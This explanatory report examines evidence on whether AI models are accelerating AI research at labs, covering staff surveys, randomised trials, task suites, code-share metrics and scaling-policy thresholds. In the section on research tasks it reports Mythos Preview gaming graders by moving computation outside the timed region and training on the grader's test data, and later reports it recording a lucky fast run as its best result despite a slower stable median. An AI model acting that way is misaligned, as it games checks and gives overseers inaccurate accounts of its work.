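In the smaller of Anthropic's two surveys on Claude Mythos Preview, one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. Four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and manage long tasks. Anthropic suspects these numbers would have dropped if it had talked with participants to clarify the question, as they did for its previous model. Participants thought the model was weak at managing vague, week-long tasks and at checking its own work.

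The larger survey asked about productivity uplift, or how many times as much work people produce with AI help as without it. Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself* describes it as a March poll of 130 people from the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

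The system card gives a similar figure, calculated as a geometric mean, and describes the spread of answers as wide. A geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* answers, so a few very large answers affect it less than an ordinary average. For example, answers of 1.5, 2, 4, 8 and 10 have a geometric mean of 3.9 and an ordinary average of 5.1.

Anthropic finds the result plausible but expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower. It explains in a footnote to *When AI builds itself* that many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or exactly what the question meant.

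### What "4×" could mean

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that outsiders could not tell what Anthropic meant by 4×. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* lists four things the number might refer to:

- how many times faster all employees would have to work, without AI, for the company to get as much done as it does now with AI (serial labour acceleration)
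- how many times more employees the company would need if none of them had AI (parallel labour acceleration)
- how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI (current work acceleration)
- what fraction of the work AI does

The same company can have very different values for each measure. Quadrupling the number of employees speeds up research much less than having each of them work four times as fast, because some steps have to happen in order and larger teams need more coordination.

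The answer also depends on which work people have in mind. Suppose that without AI, a researcher spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on other work. AI makes her coding ten times as fast, so her usual work now takes 22 hours. In the other 18 hours, while she waits for experiments to finish, she has AI build charts and extra analyses that would have taken her 180 hours by hand. She values these extras as much as 20 hours of her usual work.

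| Question | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster does she code? | 20 / 2 | 10× |
| How much faster does she do her usual work? | 40 / 22 | 1.8× |
| How much longer would everything she did this week take by hand? | 220 / 40 | 5.5× |
| How much more valuable is her week? | 60 / 40 | 1.5× |

Anthropic's question covers only projects that people would have done anyway, so it is closest to the second row. But someone who answers by looking back over the past week will probably give the figure in the third row. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys do this, which would make their estimates too high.

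Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having all its staff work about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. If that figure were 4, Redwood would expect AI to be able to fully automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four. Anthropic also distinguishes uplift from progress, and estimates that the 4× uplift its staff reported speeds up overall progress by less than 2×. Redwood wants Anthropic to publish the exact question it asked, how long people spent answering it, and how large the company's leaders think the uplift is. It would prefer answers from staff who know the different definitions well to answers from a random sample.

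An earlier questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, has the same problem. It asked staff how AI tools had affected their productivity 12 months earlier, with options such as getting 20–40% more done in the same time. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether "more done" meant more code, more finished tasks or more useful results.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April to test how much the wording of the question matters. Their median estimate of how much faster AI made their tasks was 3×. When METR asked them in three different ways how much more value they produced with AI, the medians were between 1.4× and 2×. METR had intended two of the value questions to be equivalent, but the answers differed noticeably.

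METR also examined the seven respondents who answered 10× or more on at least two value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about its earlier research on people misjudging their speed. The sample may not be representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

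The change in uplift matters more than its level for detecting acceleration. METR's respondents estimated their uplift at 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026. If they overstated both figures by the same factor, the increase of about half would still be right. However, they recalled the earlier figure a year later, and people may remember the past as slower than it was. METR wants to survey the same people again for this reason. It also advises labs to ask about value instead of speed, and to question managers or productivity researchers rather than individual staff.

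In comments that Anthropic printed in the September card for Mythos 5.1, METR said it suspected the original 4× reports were overestimates. It still expected Mythos 5.1 to give staff more uplift than Mythos Preview had.

### Felt and measured speed-up

Randomised trials can show how far people misjudge their own speed. In the first half of 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then chose at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them roughly 20% faster, an error of about 40 percentage points. METR knows of no other study that has compared measured and self-estimated speedup for the same people.

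METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). For the original developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both central estimates indicate a speedup, but the intervals also include a slowdown.

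METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the data probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting problems that AI could solve in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 10% of the time on six and 80% on the other four, the average saving is 38%. If the developer holds back those four tasks, the trial measures only 10%.

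Two other changes made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some developers also ran AI agents in the background while they worked on something else, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR is now redesigning the study, and its options include running shorter, more intensive experiments and giving everyone the same tasks.

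An uplift of 4× would mean 75% less time per task, a saving well above both intervals. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's staff had a stronger model and were doing different work. If they overestimated their saving by 40 percentage points, as the developers did in early 2025, the true saving would be 35%, an uplift of about 1.5×. That is close to Redwood Research's guess, but nobody has measured the error at Anthropic, and it may be smaller with better tools. The trials are good evidence that people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

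### Research tasks with human thresholds

Anthropic's research tasks have score thresholds, each based on how many hours a skilled person would need to reach that score. The tasks are now mostly too easy for Anthropic's models. The table shows the scores Anthropic reported for five of the tasks in June 2026.

| Task | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Human threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip | 399× | 431× | 300× = 40 hours |
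| Forecast a time series (lower error is better) | 4.55 | 4.51 | Below 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 61× | 70× | Above 4× = 4 to 8 hours |
| Train a four-legged robot | 30.9 | 29.5 | Above 12 = 4 hours |
| Write a compiler for a new programming language | 77.2% | 85.3% | 90% = 40 hours |

A model that passes these tasks may lack other skills that research needs, such as choosing a worthwhile question. Mythos 5 passed every threshold except the one for the compiler, and Anthropic did not run the tasks for Mythos 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic said it was less confident than before, partly because its most concrete tests no longer captured gains in ability.

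Large speed-up multiples are also easy to misread. In the training task, going from 61× to 70× cuts the running time from 1.6% of the original to 1.4%. The possible speed-up depends mainly on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns that the multiple is not a real-world training speed-up. The scores are more useful for comparing models with each other or with a skilled person, who needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

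Models can also cheat. In the training task, Mythos Preview moved the main computation outside the part Anthropic was timing. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the trials it flagged from the scores and had people check the best remaining results.

Effort affects the scores too. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33× on the training task, below the 51× of the older Opus 4.7. It usually judged its result good enough after one more round of improvements and stopped, although its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7.

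An outside tester set a task closer to open-ended research, which was to rediscover the five main insights behind an unpublished machine-learning result. Claude Opus 4.6 found two of them and Mythos Preview found four. The tester estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four, but also noted that the task was unusually well suited to AI because it was clearly defined and gave quick feedback.

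### How different processors distorted the training task

Before June 2026, Anthropic had not fixed the type of processor for the training task, so each run could use any of several types. A model's score is the original training time divided by the fastest time it achieves while passing all correctness tests. Those times depend on the processor, so some of the differences between models' scores came from the hardware.

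Anthropic then tested its recent models again on one fixed processor type, with about 30 trials per model.

| Model | Published speed-up | Rerun | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2.99× | 3.95× | +32% |
| Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | 16.45× | −0.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 30.09× | 30.75× | +2% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 22.33× | 35.52× | +59% |
| Mythos Preview | 42.42× | 60.81× | +43% |
| Opus 4.7 | 34.77× | 50.67× | +46% |
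| Mythos 5 | None | 69.61× | |

Anthropic says its overall picture of rapid progress is unchanged, which is right over the whole period. From Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, speed-ups grew about 14-fold in the published scores and 15-fold in the rerun. Single steps changed much more, with the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview rising from 41% in the published scores to 98% in the rerun. Without the rerun, comparing Mythos 5's new score with Mythos Preview's published score would have shown a gain of 64%, but the gain on equal hardware was 14%.

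The corrections vary too much between models for a single multiplier to fix the old scores. Some published scores were also wrong for other reasons. The card for Sonnet 4.6 printed 16.53×, although Anthropic's own analysis had given 22.33×. The June card lists 42.42× as the published score for Mythos Preview, but that model's own card printed 51.91×. The rerun score is 43% higher than the first figure and 17% higher than the second.

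### Tests built from real work

CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, uses problems that the company's engineers have solved. The model has to diagnose each problem from a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, internal messages and documents, taken from before anyone had found the cause. An AI grader then compares the model's diagnosis with the cause the engineers identified.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic expects a model that could fully replace its research staff to score at least 85%, and possibly much more. A lower score is therefore evidence that a model can't replace them, but reaching 85% wouldn't show that it can, because diagnosing a known problem is only part of the job.

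The models rank differently on CoBench than on the AECI. Mythos 5 scores higher than Mythos Preview on the AECI but 4.5 percentage points lower on CoBench. Model 2 is only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the AECI, roughly six weeks of progress at the old pace, but 12.5 percentage points above it on CoBench. A small gain in general capability can come with a large gain in a skill the lab uses, although the difference could be partly noise.

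In September, Anthropic used a slightly larger set of problems, on which Mythos 5.1 scored better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 still seemed to Anthropic somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 scored lower than Opus 5 because it ran shorter investigations. Scores from the two sets of problems aren't directly comparable, so the September scores can't extend the series from August.

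Another test measures research judgement, which most task suites leave out. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the session up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, chose between the AI's suggestion and what the researcher had done. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

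Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers went wrong, so these percentages don't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgement than they did. On another 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the grader preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is more informative because every model faced the same moments, but it covers only single steps and doesn't show whether a model could run a whole investigation.

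Anthropic tracks how often Claude completes staff members' coding tasks without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A Claude model judges success. The tasks also change over time, so the rate could rise even if the model stays the same, for example if staff learn which problems Claude handles well.

### Code written by AI and output per engineer

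Usage records cover the whole company, not just selected tasks. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase. Before the coding tool Claude Code launched in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code that never reach production. The 80% figure may be slightly too low, because the tracking system misses some of Claude's code and the code not credited to Claude includes automatically generated files.

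The share of merged code that Claude wrote doesn't alone show any speed-up. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now merges 100 a day, 80 of them written by Claude, the share is 80% but output is the same. Anthropic also reports lines of code merged per engineer per day. This number was steady from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

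Anthropic says 8× is almost certainly more than the true gain in productivity. AI may write longer code for the same job, and some of the extra work is less important. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but nobody at Anthropic would have spent four years on them, so they didn't save four years of work. People also have to review much of the code, and Anthropic says review has become a new bottleneck.

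Counting experiments instead of lines would have similar problems, because a simple activity log would count repeated runs as additional research. In one session, Mythos Preview finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one fast run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58.

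Anthropic's own estimate is much lower than 8×. In August it said that its research was significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In June it had said that the gains came mainly from carrying out engineering work, not from better research judgement. It keeps many of the measurements behind these conclusions secret.

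Outsiders can measure part of OpenAI's output because the code for its programming tool Codex is public. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors and had three AI models estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. It then added up the estimated hours for each person and day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of working days produced more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2.0% a year earlier.

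The share rose unevenly, from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.0% in the fourth and 5.1% in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's output per engineer also began to rise faster in 2026. The earliest quarter in the Codex data covers only 101 working days, so the fourfold rise over the year is less certain than the jump in early 2026.

Epoch AI treats these hours as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The AI estimates are also rough. For a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so many days near the 24-hour line could actually be above or below it. Codex is also only one product, so the data don't cover OpenAI's research on new models.

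Google's equivalent figure is older and less detailed. Dubach reports that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. The figure is for all of Google, not just Google DeepMind, and doesn't cover output per engineer. It can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 80%, because companies may count AI-written code differently. For measuring acceleration, each company's figures are best compared with its own earlier ones.

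### What each measure captures, and how late

Some of these measures respond to a change much sooner than others. A lab can test a model's skills as soon as it has a working version, but it can't measure the model's effect on staff until they have used it for a while. Anthropic said in September that its indicators of overall research speed lag somewhat, so it would struggle to measure a very recent acceleration.

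| Measure | What it captures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | Effort saved, as staff perceive it | Weeks, while staff get used to a model |
| Randomised trial | Effort saved, in measured time | Months; METR's follow-up began in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 |
| Research task suite | Task skill on clearly defined problems | Very short, as the lab can run it before release |
| CoBench | Task skill on the lab's own past problems | Very short for a new model, once the lab has prepared the problems |
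| Next-step test | Task skill in research judgement | Very short for a new model, but collecting new sessions takes months |
| AI's share of code, and code per engineer | Output | Days inside the lab; months for the public |
| Epoch AI's estimates for Codex | Output, converted into hours of unaided work | Weeks to months, as enough changes accumulate |

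## From faster capability growth to its cause

A lab's computing power, staff and training methods change at the same time as its AI tools, so faster growth in its capability scores does not show that AI caused the speed-up. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview therefore distinguishes the overall pace of progress from AI-attributable acceleration, the part of a speed-up that comes from AI doing or assisting the research. Buying more chips also speeds up progress, but it doesn't start the feedback loop in which better AI helps build even better AI.

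### What the companies' thresholds require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Under this policy, Anthropic's models cross the threshold for automated research if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, within a factor of five. They also cross it if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

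- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly to the research.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

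Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic's example uses effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. If, in a normal year, a lab triples the computing power it uses and better methods make each unit of it three times as productive, effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year. An 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

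AI can speed up research on methods more easily than it can speed up the supply of chips. If computing power still only triples in a year, methods have to improve 27-fold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. Methods normally triple each year, so a 27-fold improvement is three years of normal progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. In this example, research on methods must go three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast.

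Anthropic regards the doubling as an early warning. The August risk report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes the most acute danger as effective compute growing between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. At the normal rate of ninefold a year, those gains would take about 3 and 10.5 years respectively.

OpenAI set a higher threshold in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. A model reached the critical level for self-improvement if it worked as a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several consecutive months, it produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. In Anthropic's example, five times the normal pace would be a gain of about 59,000-fold in a year. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 referred to AI use making progress substantially faster than historical rates, but gave no number. Either company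 may have changed its wording since.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold, which they say covers the wording used by all three companies. An analyst would choose a measure of progress, work out the baseline trend and check whether a new model breaks it. This test detects a faster pace whatever its cause, but Anthropic's definition also requires a judgement about the cause.

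### Rival causes of a bend

At least five developments other than AI help could make a lab's scores rise faster.

| Cause | Likely effect on the scores | Data that would help separate it from AI help |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | A jump, then the old slope unless compute keeps growing faster | Compute used for each model, and the gain in score per tenfold increase |
| A larger model | A jump, mainly in the largest model family | Model sizes, and scores of smaller models trained at about the same time |
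| New training methods | A jump from one discovery, or a steeper slope if discoveries keep coming | Test models trained with and without the method, and records of who developed it |
| More staff | A gradual rise as new people learn the work | Headcount by team, and output per person |
| Catching up with competitors | Faster progress until the lab reaches the industry's frontier | The pace of the whole industry over the same period |

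Several of these causes can occur together, and some overlap with AI help. New methods are the hardest to separate from AI help, because AI may have helped find or test them. Even a complete record of compute and headcount would not show whether it did.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a review of the evidence from spring 2026, Todd considered two explanations for Mythos Preview most plausible: a fluke, perhaps because Anthropic had been behind on the capability index and was catching up, or an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times more to use, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times larger. Such a large increase in compute brings future gains forward, but a lab can't repeat it every few months.

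A rough calculation shows that compute alone could have been enough. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a line that rose 13.6 points a year. If scores rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute, and a normal year brings a ninefold gain, the excess corresponds to a factor of

9^(5.8 / 13.6) ≈ 2.55

A training run about two and a half times larger than the trend would therefore explain the whole excess. Training a model five times larger on the same data takes about five times the compute. But the ninefold figure is only Anthropic's illustration, and checking the explanation would require the company's internal compute records.

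Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which belong to a smaller model family, stayed on the old trend line, which also fits the larger-model explanation. But they would also have stayed on it if Anthropic had found a new training method and had so far used it only for Mythos. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to specific advances by its researchers, though the larger model size could also have contributed.

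The evidence for catching up is weaker. Outside analysts converted Mythos Preview's AECI score into about 161 points on the public index, which put it on the industry's trend. If that is right, Anthropic sped up while the industry as a whole did not. However, a reader of Todd's article pointed out that the converted score came from Anthropic's own data, so it is not independent evidence. Catching up can also explain little of any faster growth at Anthropic after June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set the public record and put Anthropic in the lead.

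Another possibility Todd mentions is that a model that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks might also manage tasks that take months. Scores on long tasks would then rise faster even if research did not speed up. The same reader objected that junior developers can be good at tasks lasting several weeks without being able to lead a large project for years. If Todd is right, progress should speed up much more on long tasks than on short ones.

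### Anthropic's four arguments

In April 2026, Anthropic's slope ratios for Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The company gave four reasons for thinking AI had not doubled its pace: interviews with its researchers, the timing of the measurement, the weak link between productivity and progress, and a check of early claims about what the model had achieved.

Anthropic interviewed the people who made the advances that it thinks explain the gains, and concluded that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the research is sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more detail, but the external findings in the system card cover the model's abilities and don't assess the interviews.

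Interviews are a reasonable way to find out who had an idea, but they are less good at showing how much longer the work would have taken without AI. The amount of code merged per engineer at Anthropic began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it. A researcher might have had an idea on her own but tested it in three weeks instead of six because Claude wrote the code. Anthropic's conclusion also covers only the gains it could trace to particular advances. Many small speedups elsewhere in the company could add up without anyone remembering them as a breakthrough.

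The argument about timing is that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it. Any AI help came from earlier models, so the bend can't show how much Mythos Preview will help build the next generation. This is correct, but it isn't evidence against AI having contributed to the bend. It would be more worrying if weaker models had already doubled the pace, because researchers were about to start using a stronger one.

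Because of the same delay, when a new model's score falls on the existing trend line, the lab still doesn't know how much that model will speed up the development of its successors. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR recommended reporting other kinds of evidence that could serve as earlier indicators of AI progress.

Anthropic also looked into early claims by staff that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. In each case the contribution was real, but smaller than it first seemed or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. In other cases, the full timeline made it less clear who deserved the credit.

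These checks are a good reason to distrust first impressions, but they provide little information about the total contribution. Suppose a model makes ten contributions that each save ten days, and staff estimate each saving at anywhere from 5 to 20 days. If staff report only the cases with the highest estimates, every reported saving will turn out to be smaller on inspection, although the true total is still 100 days. Anthropic acknowledges this selection bias. The claims also concern work done with Mythos Preview after it was built, so they are more relevant to the future pace than to the bend in April.

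Anthropic gave the most weight to evidence outside the four arguments. In daily use, Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic could imagine a model doubling the pace of progress through narrower abilities, but thought this unlikely because so much talent and compute already goes into improving models. It expected extreme abilities in a few core areas to be obvious to staff. That is plausible, but it is a qualitative judgement by the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who administers the policy, and outsiders can't easily check it.

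### Converting productivity into progress

The productivity argument is the only one of the four that outsiders can quantify. Anthropic calculates that the 4× uplift its staff estimate translates to less than 2× overall progress, because researchers also need compute to test promising ideas at scale, and additional effort tends to bring smaller gains. It calculated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger.

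Anthropic did not publish the elasticity behind this calculation, which measures how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. You can recover a value by assuming a simple formula:

pace of progress = U^e

Here U is the productivity uplift, e is the elasticity, and a pace of 1 is the pace without AI. If e is 1, doubling productivity doubles the pace. If e is 0, productivity makes no difference. An uplift ten times larger than 4× is 40×, so 40^e = 2, and

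e = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19

With this value, a 4× uplift gives 4^0.19, or about 1.3, times the progress. "Roughly ten times" is imprecise, but the imprecision hardly affects the answer. If the doubling needed an uplift of 20× or 80× instead, a 4× uplift would give 1.4 or 1.2 times the progress.

Other estimates of e are higher. Todd puts the true uplift from Mythos Preview at around 1.6×, following an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and expects this to multiply the overall pace by about 1.2. Together, these figures imply an e of about 0.39.

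| Value of e | Pace with 1.6× uplift | Pace with 2× uplift | Pace with 4× uplift | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19, implied by Anthropic's figures | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | About 40× |
| 0.39, implied by Todd's figures | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | About 6× |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4× |

If e were 0.5, the 4× uplift that staff reported would have been just enough to double the pace. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends on the value of e, which it has not published. METR did not check the calculation when it tested Mythos 5.1, because it considered Anthropic's method outside the scope of that assessment. If the 4× figure was too high, as METR suspects, a doubling is less likely. With a true uplift of 2×, for example, the pace would double only if e were 1.

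The formula is also a simplification, and a different one changes the result. Suppose researchers spend a share f of their time waiting for experiments, that AI can't shorten the wait, and that it makes the rest of their work U times as fast. Then

pace of progress = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / U)

If f is 50%, the pace stays below double however productive the researchers become. If f is 48.7%, a 40× uplift doubles the pace, as in Anthropic's estimate, but a 4× uplift multiplies it by 1.6 instead of 1.3. Both formulas fit Anthropic's published statements, so the 1.3 figure is less certain than it looks.

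How tightly compute limits research is an open question. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this in 2025, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, labour could substitute for compute, so more productive researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In another version, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two were complements, so a shortage of either would hold back progress. These results differ too much to settle the value of e.

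The exact value matters less for the April bend, because the relevant uplift came from the models that helped build Mythos Preview. According to Todd, Anthropic's researchers said in February that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive at the median. Even with an e of 0.5, a 2× uplift would multiply the pace by only 1.4. Matching Anthropic's lowest slope ratio, 1.86, would take an e of about 0.9.

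This comparison overstates how much AI could have contributed. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three weeks before its staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, so much of Mythos Preview's development must have relied on weaker models or early versions of Opus 4.6. Earlier models had also given some uplift before the bend, so the increase in uplift was less than twofold. Todd concludes that the reported uplift was too small to have caused the jump.

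The comparison is the best public argument that AI was not the main cause of the April bend, and it doesn't depend on the confidential interviews. It doesn't apply to later models, whose developers could use Mythos Preview.

### When a steady pace hides help from AI

Anthropic also proposed using overall capability growth to rule out an AI-caused acceleration. If the overall pace had not risen, it argued in April, it could be reasonably sure that AI was not speeding up progress. This fails if AI help offsets a slowdown from other causes. The slope ratio combines the two effects:

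slope ratio = change in the pace without AI × change due to AI

Suppose a lab used to gain 14 points a year, but good ideas have become harder to find, and without AI it would now gain only 7. If AI doubles that pace, the lab still gains 14 points a year. The slope ratio is 1 and the trend line is straight, even though half of the progress depends on AI.

Anthropic's later statements suggest that something like this has happened on a smaller scale. In September it repeated a conclusion from its August risk report that internal use of recent models was "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". If so, progress would have been slower without them. Anthropic did not yet see clear signs of dramatic acceleration beyond the current rate.

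The size of the hidden slowdown depends on how much productivity gains speed up progress. If AI multiplied the pace of progress by 1.3 to 1.7 and the overall pace stayed the same, the pace without AI must have fallen by 23% to 41%. Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile the straight trend line with how much AI seemed to be helping. He considered whether progress was getting harder in ways that held the pace down, but thought this explanation was a stretch.

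Anthropic had already decided in its July policy that a constant or slowing pace would not cross the threshold, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without advanced AI. It reasoned that other factors might keep slowing progress as fast as AI sped it up, in which case the trend would continue. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and acknowledges that this has been difficult to define.

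A steady overall pace can therefore show that Anthropic has not crossed this part of its threshold, provided the company doesn't expect a doubling soon, but AI could still be contributing a lot. To measure that contribution, analysts would need to estimate the pace without AI, for example from how much progress a given amount of staff time and compute used to produce, or from comparable projects run with and without AI.

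The difference would matter most if the slowdown were temporary. In the example, suppose the pace without AI had fallen from 14 points a year to 7 because of a chip shortage. When the shortage ended, that pace would return to 14, and with AI still doubling it, the lab would gain 28 points a year. The slope ratio would rise from 1 to 2 even though AI was speeding up progress by the same factor as before.

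## How choices hidden from the public can change the result

Any argument about what caused a speed-up depends on a measured change of pace. When a lab measures this with its own index, the public sees the final scores but few of the choices behind them, such as which tests the lab included, what date it gave each model and which models it left out. These choices can make steady progress look like acceleration or hide real acceleration, as can the sparse link to the public scale and the choice of breakpoint.

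### Which tests count

In April 2026, Anthropic warned that a different, equally reasonable selection of benchmarks could have given more or less weight to the strengths of Claude Mythos Preview. It used the tests its staff already tracked, a mix it called "natural", but acknowledged that this was also a selection.

An invented example shows how much the mix of tests can matter. A lab releases four models, six months apart. The second and third models each gain 5 points over the previous one in both coding and everything else. The fourth gains 12 points in coding but only 4 in everything else. One analyst builds an index in which three-quarters of the tests are coding tests, and another builds one in which a quarter are. The table treats each index as a weighted average of the two abilities, which is roughly what the real fit would give.

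| Model | Coding | Other abilities | Index, three-quarters coding | Index, one-quarter coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Second | 135 | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| Third | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Fourth | 152 | 144 | 150 | 146 |
| Slope ratio, breakpoint at the third model | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

One analyst reports that the pace has doubled, and another reports a modest rise. Neither has made a mistake, but both miss that progress outside coding slowed.

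The error can go in either direction, but a lab's own mix of tests probably favours its newest models. Staff tend to track tests in the areas they are trying to improve, so the largest gains will often come where the index has the most tests. Ho and colleagues found weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and less for images, and that Google DeepMind does the reverse. A constant preference for coding would raise both the old and new slopes. A preference for coding inflates the slope ratio only if the lab has recently focused more on coding or made faster gains there.

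Real scores give some idea of how much these choices can change the result. GPT-6 Astra's score relative to Claude Fable 5.1 is 5 points lower in software engineering than on Epoch AI's general index. At the recent pace, 5 points is about four months of progress.

Two versions of the same test can give different results. In July, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with Mythos 5 on six research tasks, and Opus 5 did better on three. Two of the tasks involved speeding up the training of a small language model. On the easier version, the speedups were nearly equal, at 68.5× for Opus 5 and 69.6× for Mythos 5. On the harder version, which starts from code that is already efficient, Opus 5 reached 14.2× and Mythos 5 reached 8.4×. A lab would have measured a gain of about 70% if it had run only the harder version, but no gain if it had run only the easier one.

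The software around the model, called the scaffold, also affects the result. On a task that involves speeding up a program for an AI chip, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold, which is about twice the first Opus 4.6 result but slightly below the second. Comparing both models on the standard scaffold is fairer, and Anthropic published the scores needed to do so. For its unpublished tests, outsiders can't check whether the set-up stayed the same from one model to the next.

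Mistakes in the set-up can have the same effect. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that limited some models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once. It reran Opus 4.6 and published the updated scores. If a lab fixed a bug like this but didn't retest its older models, the newest model would seem to have improved more than it had.

Models in the same index are also scored on different sets of benchmarks. The September score for Mythos 5.1 is based on 46 benchmarks, according to Anthropic, while the first score for Mythos 5 was based on 67. Such differences matter little if every benchmark measures the same general ability. But the score for Mythos 5.1 is too high if the missing benchmarks are the ones it would have done worst on, and too low if they are the ones it would have done best on. The published error bar doesn't account for this, because it comes from resampling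 the benchmarks the model was tested on.

### What date each model gets

Public trend lines usually use a model's release date, although the lab has had the model for some time by then. A constant delay shifts the whole line later without changing its slope, but a delay that changes over time also changes the apparent pace of progress.

In the next example, a lab finishes a model every six months, and its internal progress is a steady 15 points a year. At first it waits six months before releasing each model, then it cuts the wait to three months.

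| Model | Finished | Score | Delay | Released | Apparent pace since the previous release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
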